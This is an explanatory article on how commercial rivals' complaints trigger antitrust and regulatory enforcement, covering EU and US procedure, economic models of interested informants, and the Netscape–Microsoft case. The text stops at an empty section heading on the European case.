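# Competitor-instigated enforcement and AI oversight

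## How does a rival's complaint become an enforcement case?

Competitor-instigated enforcement is public enforcement that a commercial rival of the target triggers or materially advances. The enforcer may be a competition authority, a privacy or securities regulator, or a prosecutor. The complainant is the company or person that reports the alleged violation to the enforcer. The remedy is what the enforcer finally makes the target do or pay, such as a fine, new contract terms, or the sale of a business.

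Complaints from rivals are an ordinary part of enforcement. Officials see little of what goes on inside a market, while a competitor sees the prices, the contracts and the customers who leave. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 773/2004* (2004), the procedural rulebook for EU antitrust cases, calls complaints "an essential source of information" for detecting breaches of competition law. But people distrust complaints from competitors because a competitor stands to gain if the enforcer hurts the target. Companies that build AI models have begun to take complaints about each other to enforcers, including some about safety. Antitrust, the body of law against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers, has the most settled rules for handling rivals' complaints, so the process is clearest there.

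"Materially pushed forward" covers cases that officials would have opened later or more narrowly without the rival. It excludes cases in which the rival only answered officials' questions, as competitors do in most large merger reviews.

### Tips, formal complaints and lawsuits

A rival can reach an enforcer by three routes, which differ mainly in what the enforcer owes the rival in return.

The simplest route is an informal tip or briefing, such as a letter, a memorandum from the company's lawyers, or a meeting with staff. The European Commission calls this "market information". According to Mondaq's *Complainants and Third Parties in Commission Competition Proceedings*, the informant stays fully anonymous but has no right to a hearing later in the investigation. The Commission must send an administrative reply but has few other obligations to the informant.

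A formal complaint is a submission that the enforcer must answer with a decision. Few enforcers accept such complaints. The European Commission does for now, but it requires a named complainant, evidence, and a version of the complaint without business secrets.

The rival can also go to court itself. A private lawsuit is not public enforcement, so it is relevant here only when it prompts a public case or brings out evidence that an enforcer uses. The sponsors of the Clayton Act, the 1914 US statute that extended private damages suits to all antitrust violations, saw those suits as an important means of enforcing the law as well as a way to compensate victims.

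Companies sometimes try to use evidence from a private lawsuit to support a complaint to a regulator. In 2000, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) complained to the European Commission about Intel, its larger rival in computer processors. AMD urged the Commission to obtain documents that Intel had already handed over in a private US lawsuit brought by another company, Intergraph. When the Commission declined, AMD asked a US court for the documents. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that US courts could order disclosure for use before the Commission but did not have to, and the trial court then refused AMD's request.

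### One complaint in Brussels

An Austrian airline's complaint about two competitors shows the formal process from start to finish. The dates and reasons below come from *Laudamotion GmbH v European Commission* (2025), a judgment of the General Court, the EU's second-highest court.

In 2016 Lufthansa and Air Berlin agreed a wet lease, in which one airline rents aircraft and their crews from another, and notified it to the Commission and to the German and Austrian competition authorities. Laudamotion alleged that the lease was part of a wider secret deal. Air Berlin, which was shrinking fast, had given back a large block of take-off and landing slots at Vienna airport just before the deadline for returning them. Laudamotion believed the two airlines had timed this so that Lufthansa could pick up the slots before anyone else was ready to ask for them. Laudamotion sent the Commission a formal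 complaint on 25 September 2018.

Only someone with a legitimate interest may lodge a formal complaint, a requirement that competitors can usually meet easily. Mondaq's *The Commission's Notice on the Handling of Complaints Addressing the Public* explains that the Commission always assumes such an interest where the alleged infringement directly and adversely affects the complainant. EUR-Lex's *Complaining about businesses infringing competition rules* summarises what the complainant must provide on Form C: who the parties are, what happened, what evidence exists, what finding the complainant wants, and whether a national court or authority already has the matter. A letter that does not meet these requirements does not count as a complaint, though officials may still use it to open a case on their own initiative.

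**Priority setting.** Every potential case then goes through an initial assessment, whatever its origin. The European Union's *Case Prioritisation and Prosecutorial Discretion* (2026), a note to the OECD, describes the European Commission's process. A case team drafts a proposal, other units including the Chief Economist's comment on it, and senior managers decide whether there is enough "Union interest" in going further. Relevant factors include the size of the market and the harm to consumers, the target's market position, the effort an investigation would take weighed against the chance of proving an infringement, whether a national court could deal with the dispute, and whether the conduct has stopped. The Commission may also apply criteria it has never used before.

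The Commission aims to tell a complainant within four months what it proposes to do. Laudamotion received officials' preliminary views after one month but then waited almost four years for the formal letter. The Commission said it had to deal first with two earlier complaints by Laudamotion's parent company, and then wait for court rulings on similar questions.

If officials intend to drop a complaint, they must write to the complainant with their reasons and allow at least four weeks for a response. If the complainant doesn't reply in time, the complaint is treated as withdrawn. The complainant may ask for the documents on which officials based their provisional view, but not for other companies' business secrets. Laudamotion received its letter on 20 July 2022, replied on 2 September, and got the final rejection on 2 August 2023, 58 months after it had complained.

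The Commission's main reason was that a secret deal was not the only plausible explanation. Air Berlin was cutting its fleet by half and its routes by 77%, and might well have kept its options open until the last day. Laudamotion had also claimed that Lufthansa kept aircraft in reserve to use the slots, but the Commission calculated that the 170 weekly slots needed about four aircraft, and Lufthansa had roughly 600. Laudamotion wanted the Commission to interview Air Berlin's former managers and ask its insolvency administrators for documents, but the Commission did neither.

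**Appeal.** A formal complainant can challenge the rejection in court. Laudamotion did so and lost on 1 October 2025. The judges held that a complainant must prove its allegation, and that nobody can compel the Commission to investigate, because it has no duty to establish whether an infringement exists. The judges could review the decision for errors of fact or law, manifest errors of assessment and misuse of powers, but they could not replace the Commission's view of the Union interest with their own. Because the case had taken so long, they ordered each side to pay its own costs.

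Complainants sometimes win in court. In *Union française de l'express (Ufex), DHL International, Service CRIE and May Courier* (2000), a case brought by an association of French express couriers and DHL International, the Court of First Instance held that the Commission could not drop a complaint merely because the practice had ended after the complainants came forward. But after losing, the Commission may reject the same complaint again on better grounds, and it may reject a complaint even if it is persuaded that the target broke the law. The complainant can insist only on a careful reading of its evidence and an explanation that a court can check.

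A complaint that survives the initial assessment leads to further fact-finding and, if the evidence supports a case, to formal proceedings, which the Commissioner for Competition must approve. If the Commission then sends the target a statement of objections (its written charges), the complainant receives a non-confidential copy, may comment in writing, and may be allowed to speak at the hearing. The case remains the Commission's. The complainant is not a party and has fewer rights than the company under investigation.

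Van Rompuy (2022), in *The European Commission's Handling of Non-priority Antitrust Complaints*, studied all the Commission's rejection decisions from 2009 to 2021 and found that its practice departed from its stated criteria. Officials object that they have to spend time writing reasoned rejections for cases they have already decided not to pursue. The European Union confirmed in its 2026 note that the Commission was considering whether to abolish formal complaints. Critics accept that this would save effort but argue that it would make the Commission less accountable. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission planned to make a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, which the European Parliament and member states would then consider.

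### The American agencies

The two federal antitrust agencies in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, owe a complainant almost none of this. Anyone may write to them or ask for a meeting. The agencies apply no test of legitimate interest, and they need not meet a deadline, give reasons or issue a decision. (American usage sets a small trap here: in news about the FTC, "complaint" usually means the agency's own charging document.)

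A rival normally cannot sue to challenge an agency's failure to act on its complaint. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Congress can override that presumption, but the general antitrust laws give complainants no right to a decision.

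When the European Commission rejects a formal complaint, it issues a reasoned decision, which it has committed to publish. A failed tip to a US federal agency usually leaves no public record, so the American complaints that people know about are disproportionately the ones that succeeded.

An American rival instead has a strong right to sue on its own behalf, with triple damages if it wins. One body of law limits which competitors may recover in court, and another protects competitors who petition the government.

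### Antitrust injury

The US Supreme Court's *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977) arose from a slump in bowling. Brunswick, one of the two largest makers of bowling equipment, had sold lanes and pinsetters on credit during the boom of the late 1950s. When customers stopped paying, it took over 222 of their failing bowling centres in seven years and ran many of them itself. Three competing centres sued, arguing that the takeovers broke the Clayton Act's ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition because they brought a very large company into a market of small firms.

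The plaintiffs claimed an unusual kind of damages, the profits they would have made if Brunswick had let the failing centres close. A jury accepted this and awarded about $2.4 million, which the trial judge tripled as the statute requires.

The Supreme Court threw out the damages, even assuming that the takeovers were illegal and that the plaintiffs had lost money. Brunswick's size might have made the takeovers unlawful, but the plaintiffs would have lost the same income if a small buyer had rescued the centres or if the centres had refinanced their debts. Their complaint was essentially that Brunswick had kept competitors in business. The antitrust laws exist for "the protection of competition, not competitors", the Court wrote, quoting an earlier case. A plaintiff must therefore show *antitrust injury*, which is harm of the kind the laws aim to prevent, flowing from whatever makes the defendant's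 conduct unlawful.

Nine years later, in *Cargill v. Monfort*, the US Supreme Court (1986) extended the requirement to plaintiffs who want an injunction instead of money. Monfort, a beef packer, feared that a merger between two rivals would squeeze its margins. The Court held that a private plaintiff must show a threat of antitrust injury, and that losing profits to tougher competition does not qualify.

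This filter applies only to private plaintiffs. The FTC and the Justice Department can challenge a merger without showing that any particular firm suffered antitrust injury, and they can hear complaints from anyone. A competitor in Monfort's position, whose suit a court would reject, can take the same complaint to an agency. The agency's staff must then do the sorting that courts do under *Brunswick*.

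### Protection for petitioning government

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine mostly prevents a target from suing the complainant on the theory that setting the government on a competitor is itself anticompetitive. The doctrine rests largely on the constitutional right to petition the government. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had run a publicity campaign, partly through front groups, to win laws that would hurt long-distance truckers. The Supreme Court found no antitrust violation, even if the railroads' sole purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors. *Pennington* (1965) applied the same protection to lobbying of executive officials, and *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972) applied it to petitions before agencies and courts.

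In *California Motor Transport*, the Court also gave the exception practical force. The plaintiffs alleged that a group of trucking companies had routinely opposed rivals' applications for operating licences, with or without grounds. A pattern of baseless filings like that is a sham and loses the protection.

The Court settled the test for a single lawsuit in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). A judge first asks whether the suit was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win. If it was, the judge then asks whether the plaintiff was using the process itself to harm a competitor, through delay, legal bills or scared customers, without caring about the outcome. A suit with a reasonable basis stays protected no matter how hostile the company that filed it. The test is hard to apply to an informal tip, because an agency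 may decline a case for any reason, which leaves no clear measure of what "winning" would have been. The Court has also suggested that misrepresentations get less protection before a court or an adjudicating agency than in politics.

### Four tests for judging a case

*Brunswick* concerns the plaintiff's loss, and Noerr-Pennington disregards motive unless the petition is baseless, so neither shows whether a particular complaint did any good. Judging that requires four further questions.

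The best evidence that a complaint caused an enforcement action is an official document that credits the complainant, or a sequence of requests and replies that follows the complaint's allegations. Timing alone is weak evidence, because press reports, other complaints and officials' existing interest tend to appear around the same time.

The accuracy of a complaint's facts and of its legal conclusions need to be assessed separately, since a rival can describe a contract correctly and be wrong that it is illegal. The outcome is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. The Commission can reject a complaint it believes, and a company may settle a false one because fighting it would cost more.

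A complainant's gain from the remedy is weak evidence of a problem. When an enforcer ends an unlawful exclusion, the excluded firm benefits because competition has returned. The warning sign is a gain that customers or the public do not share, like the profits the bowling plaintiffs hoped to make from their neighbours' closure.

*Would the problem have surfaced anyway?* The Commission also learns of violations from cartel members who confess in return for leniency, whistleblowers, the press, other authorities and its own industry studies. A complaint that reveals something three years before a whistleblower would have is still useful, but less so than one that exposes what nobody else could see. The authorities already knew about the wet lease in Laudamotion's case because the airlines had notified it. The complaint's new element was the alleged coordination over slots, which Laudamotion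 could not substantiate.

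## Why might a rival's complaint serve the public, and why might it not?

An enforcer can look for violations or wait for someone to report them. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, the political scientists McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called the first method a police patrol and the second a fire alarm. They were writing about how the US Congress supervises federal agencies, which its members could never inspect in full. In a police patrol, Congress audits samples of an agency's work, most of which turns out to be in order. With a fire alarm, Congress lets citizens and interest groups see what an agency is doing and object to it, and steps in when somebody does. *Fire-alarm oversight* is the general name for relying on affected outsiders to report problems.

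The argument for relying on complaints is mostly about cost. As Cameron and Gordon (2021) summarise it in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, private parties pay for the monitoring, so Congress may still be in control even if it does little inspecting itself. Officials who expect somebody to report them also have a reason to behave well.

Companies are well placed to monitor their competitors because they already do much of this work in the ordinary course of business. A regulator would have to pay for the same information and would probably collect it less well.

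### Alarms with interests of their own

Cameron and Gordon call the person who can raise the alarm a sentinel, and they worry mainly about sentinels who aren't neutral. They draw one warning from the economist Canice Prendergast, who in 2003 modelled public agencies that hand out benefits. Clients complain when an official refuses them a benefit, rightly or wrongly, but not when they receive one they shouldn't have. The official's superiors therefore hear only about mistaken refusals. Rival companies leave a similar gap, because a firm has little reason to report a cartel it belongs to or a practice it also uses.

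A second warning comes from the courts. Three judges usually decide a case in the US federal appeals courts, and a judge who dissents can alert the Supreme Court that the other two have departed from its doctrine. Deborah Beim, Alexander Hirsch and Jonathan Kastellec showed in 2014 that the Supreme Court can stop paying attention to these alerts when a judge whose views are too extreme repeatedly dissents over small deviations the Court would rather leave alone.

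Cameron and Gordon study elections, where the sentinels are activists and the challengers who want the incumbent's job. They conclude that alarms from challengers can be extremely informative, especially when voters also hear from the incumbent, even though nobody has a stronger motive to exaggerate. Alarms from activists suffer from many of the problems Prendergast describes. A commercial rival resembles the challenger in that it wants the target's customers.

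But the result holds only if voters can check the challenger's claim at almost no cost. Otherwise, the incumbent can call the charge fake and voters have no way to tell whether it is. In a complaint between companies, the equivalent of an easily checked claim is a contract clause or a test result that an official can reproduce in an afternoon. An allegation about what two executives privately agreed is much less useful, even if the rival sincerely believes it.

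Enforcers have some influence over how informative complaints are, because they decide how hard it is to complain. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) modelled what legislators can learn from outsiders and found that the difficulty of raising an alarm affects how much they learn. A complaint that takes money and evidence to prepare is more believable than a phone call, because a company with a weak case is less likely to file one. The European Commission's demand for evidence from formal complainants serves partly to filter out weak complaints.

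### Learning from people who want to win

Economists have asked, more exactly, when a decision maker who knows nothing can get the truth from people who care only about the result. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts gave the classic answer in 1986, in a model where informants can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

Suppose a company has a safety test score between 0 and 100 and may keep it private. A sceptical official assumes the worst of any company that doesn't disclose its score. A company with a 90 then publishes to avoid being treated as a low scorer. Once the high scorers have published, the remaining companies look worse, so a company with a 60 publishes too. This continues down the scale until only the lowest scorers stay silent. The process works with a single informant, but only if the official understands the informant's motives and knows that the score exists.

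A less shrewd official who learns only what others hand over needs informants with opposed interests. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's restatement of this condition, at least one informant must want the truth known, whatever it is. A complaint by one company against another often meets the condition, because the rival wants the truth known if the target broke the law, and the target wants it known if it didn't. The condition fails when the truth is bad for both of them, as when the whole industry shares the practice.

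It is a strong assumption that interested parties cannot forge evidence. Vaccari (2023) notes that an official can always rely on them only where misreporting is too difficult or risky to be worthwhile, and that in many situations it isn't. A complainant can easily slant its summary of a contract, but faking the contract itself is riskier, so officials have reason to ask for the documents and give the covering letter less weight.

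Adding informants can even backfire. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) keeps the rule that evidence cannot be forged but assumes that disclosing it is costly, for example because of lawyers' fees or the loss of a trade secret. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that an informant wants an official to think a violation likely. Its evidence justifies a probability of 45%, but if it says nothing, the official will settle on 40%. Disclosure therefore gains it 5 points. If the cost of disclosure is also worth exactly 5 points, the informant is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent.

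If a second informant appears, the first expects the newcomer's evidence to pull the official, on average, towards what the first already believes, perhaps from 40% to 41%. Speaking up would now gain the first informant 4 points, but it still takes a gain of 5 to make speaking up worthwhile, so the first informant keeps quiet. This happens whether the two are allies or opponents. The official gains whatever the newcomer discloses but loses some of what the first informant would have disclosed, and Kartik and colleagues show that the loss can be larger than the gain.

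The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs a company more than disclosing it. In January 2015 the US road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for not reporting hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. A company facing penalties like that hides evidence only when disclosing it would make officials think worse of the company. It expects another informant's evidence to correct their view, so it has less reason to hide its own. Each informant then makes the other more forthcoming, which suggests that rivals' complaints should work better where the target already has a legal duty to report.

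All these models take the evidence as given, but somebody has to find it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it might be better to have two partisans do this than one neutral investigator. It assumes that an employer can easily verify an inquiry's decision but not how well the investigator searched, so pay has to depend on the decision.

Suppose that a search costs the investigator 1 and turns up evidence 60% of the time. She receives a reward if the decision moves in either direction and nothing if the status quo survives. If she looks only for evidence against the target, she earns the reward 60% of the time. If she also looks for evidence in its favour, the two finds may cancel out. The chance that she ends up with exactly one of them is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, and she has paid for two searches. So she does half the job and stops. (When a search succeeds less than half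 the time, a large enough reward can get her to do both.)

Assigning one advocate to each side removes the difficulty. An advocate wins when she finds evidence for her side and her opponent finds none, which happens 24% of the time, so a reward of about 4.2 covers the cost of her search. Neither advocate gains by stopping early. However, an advocate who finds evidence for the other side has an incentive to hide it.

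In a dispute between companies, each side can gain in the market by making its case, and the enforcer gets the research for free. But the argument holds only if both sides are able to argue. A large complainant can outspend a start-up that has no budget for lawyers, and a target cannot answer a confidential tip it has never seen. The enforcer then hears only one side, and its own staff have to argue the other.

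The order in which the two sides speak also matters. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) extends the same model to two periods. If both advocates search at once and one finds something early, the other can no longer win outright and will keep looking only if a draw pays as well. Paying for draws is expensive because it rewards advocates who did nothing. Letting the sides take turns is cheaper but slower. The paper also describes earlier work by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, who found that a firm inclined to keep the status quo should first hear from the department that wants a change, and ask the other department for a rebuttal only if the first finds evidence. Enforcers follow the same logic when they make a complainant substantiate its allegations before involving the target, which spares innocent companies a good deal of expense.

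### Complaints as a way to raise rivals' costs

The standard argument that a rival's complaint may not serve the public comes from Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A dominant firm that cuts prices to ruin a competitor loses money at once, often faster than its smaller victim, in the hope of profits that may never come. If the firm instead makes the competitor's operations more expensive, the competitor cuts its output and the firm gains straight away, even if the competitor stays in the market. This strategy is called *raising rivals' costs*. One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors while costing the firm behind it almost nothing.

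A firm can profit from a rule that it also has to obey. Suppose a rival makes a product for 100 per unit and the market price is also 100. The complainant makes the same product for 80, so its margin is 20. A new rule then adds 10 per unit to the rival's costs and 4 to the complainant's. The rival's cost rises to 110, and the market price rises to match. The complainant's cost rises to 84, so its margin grows to 26.

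This depends on the rival's cost setting the price. That happens when many small competitors are just breaking even and can easily expand or shrink, so that any increase in their costs goes straight into the price. Otherwise the price rises by less. In Salop and Scheffman's set-up, a dominant firm facing a fringe of small ones, and with the dominant firm's output held constant, the price rises by this fraction of the increase in the rivals' marginal cost:

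1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × ε<sub>s</sub>))

Here ε measures how strongly customers respond to the price, ε<sub>s</sub> measures how strongly the rivals' supply responds to it, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. If the complainant has half the market (σ = 0.5), with ε = 1 and ε<sub>s</sub> = 2, the fraction is one half. The price then rises by 5, and the complainant gains 1 per unit instead of 6. If customers are twice as responsive (ε = 2), the price rises by only 3.3, and the rule costs the complainant about 0.7 per unit. The same request to a regulator can therefore be predatory in one market but leave the complainant worse off in another.

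The complainant's gain also doesn't show whether the rule is worth having. In the first version of the example, customers pay 10 more per unit. All of that covers the cost of complying on the rival's units, while on the complainant's units 4 covers compliance and 6 is extra profit. If the rule prevents harm worth 15 a unit, the public comes out ahead despite the complainant's extra profit, but if it prevents harm worth 2, the public loses.

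Salop and Scheffman cite *Pennington*, a coal industry case that fits the pattern and is one of the two that gave the Noerr-Pennington doctrine its name. In Oliver Williamson's analysis, an industry-wide wage agreement hurt small producers who relied on labour more than large mechanised ones, so the large producers could benefit from paying higher wages.

Going through the government is an especially cheap way to do this. Scheffman and Higgins's *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs* counts actions that get the government to exclude or hamper a competitor among the obviously cost-effective strategies. A complainant pays for a few letters and some lawyers' time, while the target may have to produce years of documents and explain to its customers why it is under investigation, even if officials eventually find nothing.

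They also admit how little the theory proves. Scheffman had worked as an economist on the FTC's case against the big oil companies, which were suspected of buying up crude oil to squeeze independent petrol sellers. In the companies' files, staff often worried about the independents and hinted at shutting them out. But the sales data showed that the independents were growing and gaining market share, largely because the oil companies were selling them surplus fuel. Scheffman concluded that investigators should check the basic facts first.

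In the formal models, too, a cost-raising strategy can push the price up or down, and can even leave its supposed victims better off. Scheffman and Higgins add that the theory does not help distinguish such a strategy from ordinary hard competition. The US government had this trouble in the big monopolisation cases of the 1970s, where by their account its economic theories were sound enough but its evidence was inadequate. An accusation that a rival's complaint is an attempt to raise costs therefore needs evidence about costs and prices, just as the complaint needs evidence about the violation.

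The theory can also serve complainants. In the 1980s Thomas Krattenmaker and Steven Salop proposed treating conduct as illegal if it let a firm raise prices above the competitive level by raising its rivals' costs. A reply published by the Cato Institute noted that courts had only recently stopped treating injury to a competitor as enough to show a violation, and argued that the proposal gave a new opening to firms whose real grievance was tougher competition. Krattenmaker and Salop's test does require a price increase that hurts customers, which is a fair answer to this objection, but a competitor can easily allege one.

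Baumol and Ordover (1985) argue in *Use of Antitrust to Subvert Competition* that a firm that can't match a more efficient competitor may use an antitrust complaint to restrain it. In private American lawsuits, the prospect of triple damages makes this more tempting. They also argue that competitors have more reason to object to mergers that help customers than to mergers that harm them. If a merger lets two companies raise their prices, the other companies in the market benefit, because customers turn to them and they can charge more as well. If the merger makes the two companies cheaper or better, the others suffer. Monfort, the beef packer whose case the Supreme Court rejected in 1986, feared this kind of tougher competition.

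Baumol and Ordover's argument works for mergers between direct competitors where the worry is higher prices. It works much less well when the merged company could cut others off from something they need, such as a component or a sales channel. Such a merger can harm both the competitor and the public, and the competitor may be the first to notice. The argument therefore gives officials good reason to ask which kind of harm a complainant is describing, but not to ignore complaints altogether. It also means that officials should not treat competitors' silence about a merger as a sign that it is harmless.

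### Bootleggers and Baptists

A complainant rarely admits to wanting higher profits. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how self-interest and moral argument end up supporting the same rule. Laws in parts of the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on religious grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had reason to support them because the laws closed their legal competitors for one day a week. The Baptists supply a reason that a politician can repeat in public, and the bootleggers supply money or quiet support, without the two groups needing to meet. *Bootleggers and Baptists* now refers to any coalition in which one group backs a rule for profit and another on moral grounds.

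In their 2014 book *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle and Adam Smith (a present-day economist) described several ways a company and a moral group that want the same rule can relate to each other. The company may simply borrow the group's language, or it may finance the group. A politician may bring the two together. Sometimes they pursue the rule without dealing with each other.

Yandle's bootleggers wanted a law that closed the shops on Sundays without reducing demand, because a law that stopped Sunday drinking would have ruined their best day of sales. They therefore cared far more about the form of the rule than its aim.

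The standard modern example is the regulation of American coal power after the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977. The government could have limited sulphur emissions and let each new power plant decide how to comply, and many would have burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Instead, the rules required new plants to remove a set percentage of the sulphur from whatever coal they burned, which in practice meant installing expensive equipment called scrubbers. Both approaches promised cleaner air, but the scrubber requirement also protected eastern mines, because a plant that had to buy scrubbers anyway had much less reason to buy western coal. Producers of high-sulphur eastern coal and the miners' union backed the requirement, and so did environmental groups. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Ackerman and Hassler, 1981) describes the episode.

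A rival's interest in the remedy may also differ from the public's. A complainant who says that a competitor's product is dangerous could ask the enforcer to require a repair, a warning label or a withdrawal from sale. A repair might keep customers just as safe as a withdrawal, but the complainant would benefit most from a withdrawal.

The theory's obvious weakness is that anyone who looks for a bootlegger after the fact will find one, because almost every rule leaves some company better off. To be useful, the theory has to predict in advance which firms will support which version of a rule. It would count against the theory if the firms backing a rule were regularly the ones it hurt most relative to their competitors, if they were indifferent between a version that favoured them and an even-handed one, or if lawmakers adopted the same rules whether or not any firm stood to gain.

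Researchers have tested parts of this. In 1982, Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick examined share prices in industries facing stricter rules, including cotton mills under new dust limits and metal smelters under pollution limits. Share prices rose around some of the decisions, as one would expect if investors thought the rules would hold back competitors. John Hughes, Wesley Magat and William Ricks reexamined the cotton-dust case in 1986 and did not find the gain. These studies depend heavily on identifying the day investors first learned of a rule, which is hard because rules usually emerge over years. Even a clear rise in share prices would show only that some firms benefited, not that they brought the rule about or that the moral campaigners made any difference.

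A more direct test came from Arkansas, where many counties still forbid the sale of alcohol. Jeremy Horpedahl reported in 2021 that liquor sellers in neighbouring counties had put money into campaigns against legal sales. Churches also opposed legal sales. This is very close to Yandle's original story, with legal shops in place of the bootleggers, and it's good evidence that such coalitions exist. It doesn't show how common they are in fields where moral and commercial arguments are harder to tell apart.

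The larger objection is that mixed motives do not make a rule bad. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that has applied the theory to AI legislation, concedes that many safety advocates are sincere and that such alliances need not be cynical, but argues that the result is the same as if industry had lobbied for the law directly, with the same costs to consumers and innovation. That argument leaves out any benefits of the rule. Scrubbers did remove sulphur, and an analyst who counts only the eastern mines' profits misses that benefit. Costs are an argument against a rule only once someone has compared them with its benefits or found a cheaper way to get the same benefits.

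A cheaper alternative also gives officials a practical test of a complainant's motives. The earlier rule added 10 to the rival's costs and 4 to the complainant's. If another rule protected customers equally well and added 5 to both, the price and the complainant's cost would each rise by 5, leaving its margin unchanged. A complainant who mainly cares about protecting customers should be content with the second rule, so one who insists on the first, and can't explain what extra protection it provides, probably cares more about the 6 it would add to its margin.

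### How much should a complaint change an official's mind?

Both cases bear on how likely an alleged violation is to be real when the complaint comes from a company that would certainly gain from a penalty.

In a hypothetical example, an industry has 100 suspected violations, of which 30 are real. Rivals report 80% of the real ones (24) and 40% of the other 70 (28). Officials receive 52 complaints, of which 24, or 46%, are sound. The other 28 needn't be lies, since a company that keeps losing customers easily persuades itself that a more successful rival is cheating.

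That is a modest improvement on the 30% the official would get by picking suspicions at random. Now suppose rivals become more careful and report only 10% of the suspected violations that are not real. The official then receives 24 sound complaints and 7 unsound ones, so 77% are sound. Getting rivals to report every real violation would help much less. If they still reported 40% of the suspected violations that are not real, 30 of the 58 complaints would be sound, or 52%.

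How much an official learns from a complaint depends on the ratio between the two reporting rates. In the first case a rival is twice as likely to report a real violation as an unreal one, and in the second it is eight times as likely. If a rival reported everything, the ratio would be one and the official's estimate would stay at 30%, which is the extreme form of the crying-wolf problem. A company with a strong commercial motive can still be a good source if it complains much less often when nothing is wrong. Checkable claims help because a company gains little from an allegation that officials can disprove in a day.

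The absence of a complaint is also informative, since only 6 of the 48 unreported suspicions in the first case are real. But this inference assumes that rivals have a reason to report every kind of violation. If the 6 are mostly cartels or industry-wide practices, competitors' complaints won't reveal them, and officials will have to patrol for them.

A second complaint about the same conduct adds less evidence than it seems to. If two rivals formed their views independently, each with the first set of reporting rates, complaints from both would raise the probability from 46% to 63%. But competitors usually lose business to the same company for the same reasons, and they may share a trade association or law firm. At the extreme, if the second company would complain in exactly the same cases as the first, the probability stays at 46%.

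Complaints are less likely to be right when violations are rare. If only 5 of the 100 suspicions are real, the official receives 4 sound complaints and 38 unsound ones at the original reporting rates, so fewer than one in ten is right. With the more careful rivals, the share is still only about 30%. Whether that justifies an investigation depends on what is at stake. At those odds, an official could reasonably drop a complaint about discounts but would have to look into a report that a dam was about to fail.

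## What did rivals' complaints achieve in technology antitrust?

Microsoft, Intel and Google have each faced a major antitrust case that a competitor prompted or pushed forward. The European Commission won most of what it sought from Microsoft and Google but lost most of its case against Intel. The US government won only part of its case against Microsoft. The complainants often gained little from the official remedies, which tended to arrive after they had lost the market. Several gained much more from private settlements, in which the target paid them and they stopped helping the enforcer. In a later dispute over cloud computing, two large companies bid against each other for control of a complaint.

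### Netscape and the American case against Microsoft

In the mid-1990s Netscape made the leading web browser, Navigator. Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran most personal computers, was building a competing browser, Internet Explorer. A 1994 consent decree, a court-approved settlement with the Justice Department, restricted how Microsoft could license Windows to computer makers.

Netscape was already in contact with the department when its lawyer, Gary Reback, wrote an eight-page letter to Joel Klein of the Antitrust Division on 12 August 1996. The text appears in Digi.no's *Brevet fra Netscape* (1996). Reback alleged that Microsoft had violated both the decree and antitrust law, including by manipulating the interfaces through which programs communicate with Windows, by predatory pricing, and by building its own internet products into its server software. According to the Los Angeles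 Times' *Microsoft Calls Netscape’s Claims ‘Bizarre’*, the most damaging allegation was that Microsoft charged computer makers more for Windows 95 if they also shipped Navigator. Microsoft denied this.

Five weeks after Reback's letter for Netscape, the Justice Department told Microsoft to expect a new request for information. Microsoft (1996) blamed "complaints from competitors". That is fairly good evidence that the letter had an effect, although Microsoft had a motive to blame its rivals. But the department had sent similar requests in the summer of 1995, a year before the letter, so Netscape pushed forward an existing inquiry.

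In October 1997 the department asked a court to enforce the decree, and in May 1998 it brought a much broader case alongside 20 states and the District of Columbia. The suit, reproduced in InternetNews' *Complete Text Of DOJ/Microsoft Antitrust Suit*, first alleges that, at a private meeting in 1995, Microsoft executives tried to persuade Netscape not to compete. Netscape's chief executive, James Barksdale, later called this an explicit proposal to divide the market. Microsoft denied any attempt at intimidation.

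The trial judge ruled against Microsoft in 2000 and ordered its break-up. In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the break-up but upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly (D.C. Circuit, 2001). Netscape's browser, Navigator, threatened that monopoly because developers might one day write programs for Navigator instead of Windows. Microsoft had responded with licence terms that stopped computer makers from removing its own browser, Explorer, or promoting Navigator, and with deals that shut Navigator out of internet providers' software. The harm to Netscape mattered legally because it also protected Windows from competition.

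Netscape's complaint was most useful where contracts could confirm it, and other parts fared worse. The judges held that Microsoft could lawfully give Explorer away, and they reversed the finding that it had tried to monopolise browsers, which had relied partly on the 1995 meeting. They sent a claim about tying Explorer to Windows back for reconsideration under a test that was harder for the government to meet, and the department dropped the claim.

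Under a settlement in November 2001, Microsoft agreed to license some of the technical specifications that let other software communicate with Windows PCs, and to let computer makers and users hide certain Microsoft programs, including its browser. The trial court approved these terms a year later. The settlement came too late to help Netscape, which had already lost the browser war (The 1995 Blog, 2015). AOL bought Netscape in 1999, before the trial judge had ruled. In 2002 AOL's successor sued Microsoft over the damage to Netscape, and it received $750 million in a 2003 settlement.

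### Four exits from the European case

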